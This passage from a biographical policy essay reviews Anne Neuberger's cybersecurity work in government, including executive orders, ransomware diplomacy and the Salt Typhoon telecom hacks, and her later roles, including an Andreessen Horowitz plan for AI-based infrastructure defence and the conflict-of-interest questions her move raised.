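The weak point was that suppliers vouched for themselves. Biden tried to address this in his last cybersecurity order, Executive Order 14144, which he signed on 16 January 2025, the day before Neuberger left. It would have made suppliers send evidence to CISA for checking, and the national cyber director would have published the results.

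President Trump removed that requirement and the section on digital identity from Biden's order in June 2025 through Executive Order 14306, which amended the order without revoking it. The 2021 order stayed in force, but in January 2026 Trump's budget office ended the government-wide demand for suppliers' statements and let each agency decide what to ask for. In June 2026 Trump rescinded NSM-8 and gave the NSA more authority over national security systems, according to HSToday's *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*.

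The work on protecting encryption from quantum computers has lasted better. A large enough quantum computer could work out the secret keys behind elliptic-curve certificates, like those in the 2020 Windows flaw. Spies can also record encrypted messages now and read them once such a computer exists, so the encryption has to be replaced before then. In May 2022, Biden's memorandum NSM-10 told agencies to list their vulnerable systems and aim to remove as much of the risk as was feasible by 2035. NIST published the first three replacement standards in August 2024. Trump's 2025 order kept a shorter set of instructions on the switch, including a 2030 deadline for agencies to support a newer version of the protocol that secures web traffic.

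### From voluntary to compulsory rules

Private companies own most American critical infrastructure. Neuberger said at CSIS that NSC staff had reviewed the government's powers over these companies' security and found them "largely piecemeal". She planned to use existing powers fully, ask Congress for any that were missing, and rely on voluntary programmes in the meantime.

Pipelines were the simplest case, because the Transportation Security Administration could already issue binding directives. After the Colonial attack, it required operators to report incidents, look for weaknesses and practise their response. In the electricity industry, the government gave chief executives classified briefings and asked them to install systems that could detect and block an intruder. By Neuberger's count, about 150 companies serving 90 million Americans did so voluntarily, though she gave no figure for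 intrusions caught.

The Biden administration's attempt to regulate the cybersecurity of water systems failed. Neuberger said in October 2021 that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) needed a new law before it could impose security practices on water systems. Congress did not pass one, and in March 2023 the EPA instead told states that existing law already required them to cover cybersecurity in their regular inspections of these systems. Missouri, Arkansas and Iowa sued, and two associations of water utilities joined them. They argued that the EPA had exceeded its powers and had made a new rule without the required public consultation. A federal appeals court suspended the policy in July, before ruling on the merits, and the EPA withdrew it in October.

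Neuberger's last argument for compulsory rules came from the hacking of telephone companies. In 2024 investigators found that Chinese hackers known as Salt Typhoon had broken into American networks, taken customers' call records and gained access to some private communications. Officials counted at least eight victims in early December. The Record's *US adds 9th telecom company to list of known Salt Typhoon targets* reported that Neuberger raised the number to nine on 27 December, because another company had found the hackers after the government explained how to look for them. The count was therefore a minimum that depended on how thoroughly companies had searched.

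She said a single administrator's account at one company had given access to more than 100,000 routers. "We know that voluntary cyber security practices are inadequate", she told reporters, according to Security Affairs' *China-linked APT Salt Typhoon breached a ninth U.S. telecommunications firm*. In January 2025 the Federal Communications Commission ruled that telephone companies had a legal duty to secure their networks. The commission reversed the ruling that November under its new Republican leadership.

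Her case for compulsory rules was strong, since large, wealthy companies had neglected basic precautions. But without new laws from Congress, most of the administration's rules depended on agencies reinterpreting existing laws, and a court or the next administration could easily reverse those interpretations.

### The Counter Ransomware Initiative

In October 2021, the White House brought together 31 countries and the European Union to fight ransomware. The gangs behind it often live in one country, rent servers in another and launder their proceeds in a third, so no single police force can deal with them. Neuberger ran the project and divided the work among the members. At the first meeting, India led the discussion of how to withstand attacks, Australia led on disrupting the gangs, Britain on cryptocurrency and Germany on diplomacy. Members later set up systems for sharing information about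 attacks, and the US Treasury promised to share details of digital wallets that criminals used.

At the 2023 meeting, members issued a statement that institutions under their national governments should not pay ransoms. It didn't cover private companies like Colonial, which make most of the large payments, although headlines called it a pledge never to pay.

The table shows the initiative's growth alongside two imperfect measures of ransomware. The payment figures are worldwide estimates by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency and often revises its estimates as it identifies more criminal wallets. The complaint figures count reports that American victims made to the FBI, but many victims never report an attack.

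| Year | Members at the annual meeting | Estimated payments | Complaints to the FBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31 countries and the EU | $983 million | 3,729 |
| 2022 | 36 countries and the EU | $567 million | 2,385 |
| 2023 | 50, including the EU and Interpol | $1.25 billion | 2,825 |
| 2024 | 68, including several international bodies | $814 million | 3,156 |

Some of Neuberger's biographies credit her with convening 71 countries, which is probably a later count of all members, including organisations. In October 2024, at least six of the 68 members were organisations, such as the Council of Europe and the Organization of American States, and about 62 were countries.

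Payments rose and fell while membership only grew, so the figures are weak evidence that the initiative itself reduced ransomware. Payments fell in 2024 even though complaints rose, which is encouraging because it suggests that fewer victims were paying or that they were paying less. But that February, police in Britain, the United States and other countries had broken into the systems of LockBit, one of the largest gangs, and another large gang shut down soon afterwards. The initiative may have made such police cooperation easier, but it could do little about Russia, which was not a member and where many of the criminals lived.

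### Artificial intelligence

Neuberger's title included "emerging technology", which covered AI, and her documented work on AI mostly concerned cybersecurity. At the CSIS event she described models that sorted malicious software by how dangerous it was, and predicted that AI would help programmers write safer code. The January 2025 order, which her office helped prepare, called for a trial of AI in defending energy systems. Trump's amendments removed the trial but kept an instruction for agencies to track and manage flaws in AI software.

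Biden also issued the first national security memorandum on AI on 24 October 2024, as EPIC's *Presidential Directives on Cybersecurity and AI* records. It dealt with the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. Many NSC officials worked on it, and there is no good public evidence of how much Neuberger contributed.

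## What has she done since leaving government?

Neuberger left the White House on 17 January 2025 and took up posts at universities and think tanks. In April, Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation announced her as its Payne Distinguished Lecturer, as Friedman (2025) reported in *Former NSC cyber official Neuberger joins Stanford security policy center*. The post involved guest lectures, mentoring and her own research. In May she joined the board of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank (CNAS, 2025).

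That July the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London made her a distinguished fellow for an initial three years. RUSI also listed her as a strategic adviser to Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory and as a fellow of the Hoover Institution, a policy research centre at Stanford. Hoover later announced that she would hold a named fellowship for the 2025–26 academic year while leading a project on deterrence and AI. In April 2026 the think tank CSIS appointed her to its board of trustees.

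### A strategy to deter China

In June 2025 Neuberger told a conference that she was not confident that critical American infrastructure was safe from cyberattack, Route Fifty reported in *'I do not have confidence' that US infrastructure is cyber-secure* (2025). That August she explained why in a Foreign Affairs article, which Village Voice News reposted as *China Is Winning the Cyberwar* (2025).

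The article opens with Salt Typhoon, the Chinese hacking of telephone companies that she had dealt with in her last months in office. She also worried about Chinese malware in American energy, water, pipeline and transport systems. The hackers had done little spying there, so she concluded they were preparing for sabotage. In a crisis over Taiwan, China could threaten to disrupt the railways that move American forces, or to black out the East Coast, and the threat alone might keep the United States from intervening.

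Neuberger traced part of China's advantage to censorship. Beijing built the Great Firewall to block foreign websites and political speech, but the same technology can detect malicious code on its way to a power station. The US government can't monitor many private networks without their owners' consent, and thousands of companies buy whatever protection they can afford. As a result, nobody knows how well American systems would withstand a Chinese response, so an American president can't convincingly threaten cyber retaliation.

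Her main remedy was the digital twin, a virtual copy of a physical system that uses live data from the real one. She wanted the government and private owners to build twins of several hundred of the most sensitive systems, starting with the electricity grid. A water company, for example, could simulate an attack on each of its pumps and valves. If most attacks lowered pressure in a few streets but one cut off a hospital, the company would know what to fix first. Staff could also compare the real system with the twin and investigate when a valve behaved oddly.

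She also wanted the United States to be able to attack military systems that China would need in a crisis, and to tell Beijing that planting malware in certain civilian systems would cross a red line. American officials would have to reveal enough about their abilities to be believed, but not so much that China could fix its weaknesses. She wrote that Russia had made that mistake in Ukraine, where the blackouts it caused years before the 2022 invasion led Ukraine to improve its grid's defences.

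The digital twins are the more convincing half of this strategy, because companies can't repair everything and need a way to choose what to fix. They would be hard to build, though, and Neuberger acknowledged that owners might regard the necessary data as proprietary. An accurate model of a power grid's weak points would also be valuable to hackers.

A more basic problem with the red line is that, by Neuberger's own account, China has already planted the malware. The United States would have to either retaliate for something it has so far tolerated or let China ignore the line from the start. The Biden administration's existing warning that it would treat a cyberattack with physical effects as an act of war is easier to enforce because it applies to damage that has not yet happened.

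### The job at Andreessen Horowitz

About a week after the article appeared, Axios reported that she had joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z (*Former top Biden cyber official joins VC firm Andreessen Horowitz*, 2025). She was a part-time senior adviser until June 2026, when she became a general partner and the firm's first head of global affairs.

A venture capital firm raises money from outside investors, buys stakes in young companies and profits if they grow. General partners are its senior members and usually receive a share of the profits. a16z asked Neuberger to build technology partnerships with allied countries, in fields such as AI, robotics, defence and cybersecurity, and to advise the firm and its companies on geopolitics and foreign regulation. For instance, a start-up that wants to sell unmanned boats to an allied navy would need to know who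 makes the decision, which rules apply and whether the government will insist on building some of the boats in its own country.

She planned to hire a team and start with the firm's growth-stage companies, which already have a business and want to expand, according to Axios' *Anne Neuberger joins a16z to lead global affairs*. Ben Horowitz, who founded the firm with Marc Andreessen, told Axios that nobody else there had her level of government relationships. Allied governments may benefit from her work, but she works for the firm, its companies and the investors whose money it manages.

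Her appointment was surprising because both founders had supported Donald Trump in 2024. Axios reported that Neuberger had worked on an executive order on AI that seemed to have been the founders' breaking point with Biden. She implied that she had not fully agreed with the order because it focused on AI's risks and largely left out its benefits. Horowitz played down her role in it. Both comments came as she was joining a firm that had opposed the order, so they are weak evidence of what she thought or did at the time of the order.

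### Allies and Chinese AI models

Neuberger set out her view of the job in an essay for a16z in June 2026. She wrote that American technology was the standard almost everywhere in the 2000s, but that governments now worry about who controls their digital systems and supply chains. She said allies want joint ventures and shared production as well as American products. She had recently visited Japan with the firm and met the prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, to explore partnerships in unmanned vessels, AI and cybersecurity.

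She argued that the United States and its allies should build on a common technology foundation. She named open Chinese AI models, which anyone can download and adapt, as the main rival. She admitted that their exact share of use was hard to know, because counting the systems that run them gives a different answer from counting the text they process, but she thought the trend was clear. In the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' 2026 interview *What Winning the AI Race Really Means*, she said that winning depended on whether the world chose to use a country's technology, as well as on building the best model. CSIS advertised its 17 September 2026 event, *Technology Is Security*, with the similar argument that technology leadership is security.

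Adoption matters for security because a country that runs its hospitals or ministries on foreign technology depends on whoever maintains it. But that also gives allies a reason to limit their dependence on American companies. A downloaded model gives its users some independence, because they can run it on their own computers without the developer's permission. Joint production might ease the allies' worries if it gave them real control over the technology, but assembling American products locally would do much less.

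### A defence plan led by company chiefs

While still an adviser, Neuberger discussed AI and hacking in *Cyber Resilience in an AI World*, an episode of a16z's policy podcast. She said AI lets attackers "jiggle every virtual doorknob continuously", but she expected it to help defenders more. An attacker needs only one way in, while defenders have to protect everything and still do much of the work by hand, so they have more to gain from automation. For example, if an employee's account behaved strangely, a company could suspend it automatically and investigate afterwards. She also said health privacy rules and European data protection law could stop companies from sharing the data they needed for defence.

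The early evidence for her prediction is discouraging, though she may prove right in the long run. Two of her colleagues at the firm, Ezra and Zhang (2026), wrote in *Defense in Depth, Rebuilt for Machine Speed* that AI had made it easy to turn a flaw into a working attack, while the time companies took to install fixes had barely changed.

On 12 November 2026, Andreessen Horowitz published a plan for defending infrastructure with AI. EconoTimes, in *Andreessen Horowitz proposes AI cyber defense for critical US operators*, credited Neuberger with the plan's argument and several of its proposals. The plan can reasonably be considered largely hers, though colleagues may have contributed.

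The plan covers power, banking and payments, water, communications and hospitals. It concentrates on a few hundred operators and shared suppliers whose failure could spread across the country. A company that supplies electronic records to many hospitals, for example, could matter more than any single hospital. AI would find exposed systems, rank them and generate fixes. Some industrial equipment stays in service for more than 20 years and can't accept updates without risking an outage, so the AI might write a firewall rule to protect it.

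Company chiefs would have to make specific commitments:

- Take control systems off the direct internet.
- Show that essential operations can run manually for 72 hours.
- Contain critical weaknesses by an agreed deadline, with a software fix or some other protection.

A White House body called the Super Intelligence Force would set national targets, and industry groups would submit progress figures every month. Power companies, telecoms firms, banks and hospitals would hold a joint exercise within three to six months. Digital twins, the centrepiece of her 2025 article, would come in a later phase.

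The 72-hour test is the best part of the plan, because a company can show fairly clearly whether it passes. The checking is weaker, because company boards would vouch for progress and regulators would accept their word in place of duplicate audits. Biden's 2021 cybersecurity order had the same weakness, which his January 2025 order tried to fix. The plan also includes possible temporary liability protection, since companies may avoid looking for flaws if finding them could get them sued.

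In December 2024 she had called voluntary security practices inadequate, and in the Foreign Affairs article she still wanted regulators to supervise companies more consistently. The 2026 plan relies more on the companies themselves. Her new employer may have influenced the change, but a simpler explanation is that courts, Congress and the Trump administration had blocked or reversed much of what she had tried to make compulsory, so a plan that company chiefs would accept had a better chance of being adopted.

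### Securing America's Infrastructure Foundation

Small public institutions can seldom afford the defences that such plans assume. On 15 October 2026, Neuberger announced a charity for them in *Introducing Securing America's Infrastructure Foundation*. It offers small cities, school districts and rural hospitals free software, training and help when hackers attack. Its specialists are supposed to work alongside local staff until they can manage the defences themselves. Its early work will focus on cybersecurity, including using AI to find flaws in the code of devices such as MRI scanners.

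The foundation will start with a pilot in two small cities in different regions and aims to reach about five to ten "anchor cities" within five years. Andreessen Horowitz's founding partners have committed $25 million. Neuberger runs it as a volunteer and plans to hire an executive director later. The board includes Stephen Goldsmith, a former mayor of Indianapolis, and Phil Venables, who was the first chief information security officer at both Goldman Sachs and Google Cloud.

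The launch announcement did not name the two cities, and no results had appeared by early December 2026. Spread evenly over five years and ten cities, $25 million would come to $500,000 per city per year, which could pay for a few specialists and some software. Divided among the country's 1,800 rural hospitals, it would come to only about $14,000 each in total. The foundation is therefore best understood as a trial of a method that governments or larger donors might copy. Two cities are too few to show whether the method prevents attacks, since either might escape one by luck. A better early measure would be how quickly they fix flaws and restore their systems in drills.

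### The question of commercial interest

Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) invests in companies that would gain from the policies Neuberger argues for. It led the first funding round for Neo, a start-up that secures computers running AI agents, according to a16z's *Investing in Neo*. In August 2026 the firm raised a $1.1 billion fund for AI infrastructure, including chips and robots, according to Deutscher's (2026) *Andreessen Horowitz raises $1.1B AI infrastructure fund for chips, robots and more*. A national programme of AI-based defence would create customers for security companies, and partnerships with allies would open foreign markets to the firm's other investments. Ezra and Zhang's article described six "generational opportunities" in cyber defence and appeared six days before the November plan.

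Critics have objected to the firm's closeness to government. In *Andreessen Horowitz is shaping AI policy*, a survey of the firm's investments for the watchdog group the Midas Project, Johnston (2026) complained that the firm had helped launch a $100 million political fund and that former partners had taken important government jobs. When Marc Andreessen joined a Pentagon advisory board in June 2026, Stanciuc (2026) wrote in *Marc Andreessen joins the Pentagon's board, and the old line blurs* that he would advise on decisions in which his firm had billions at stake, though she noted that this was legal. Both writers criticize the firm and its founders, and neither accuses Neuberger of wrongdoing.

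Her own move was from government to an investor, which raises a slightly different worry. An investor can profit from the contacts and inside knowledge that officials build up at public expense. Officials who hope for such jobs may also go easy on the industry while still in office, though there is no evidence that Neuberger did.

The main argument for such moves is that private companies build the most advanced AI and own most of the infrastructure that needs protecting, so government needs people who understand those companies, and the companies need people who understand national security. Neuberger made a related case in a spring 2026 essay, *The Jewish Case for Public Service*, writing that too many talented graduates were choosing Silicon Valley and Wall Street because they thought government was too bureaucratic for them to achieve anything. She urged American Jews, as an act of gratitude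 to the country, to set up a programme that would pay students' tuition in exchange for five years of government service. It could also arrange "tours of duty" for mid-career professionals, who would move in and out of government. Her own career roughly fits that pattern, although she stayed in government for more than 17 years.

Her record also suggests that she didn't adopt her views to suit the firm. She was predicting in 2021 that AI would help programmers write safer code, and she made her case about China before the firm announced her first role with the company. But she now has a financial reason to keep holding these views and to prefer solutions that companies can sell. Her proposals warrant the same scrutiny as any industry plan, especially where companies would check their own progress.
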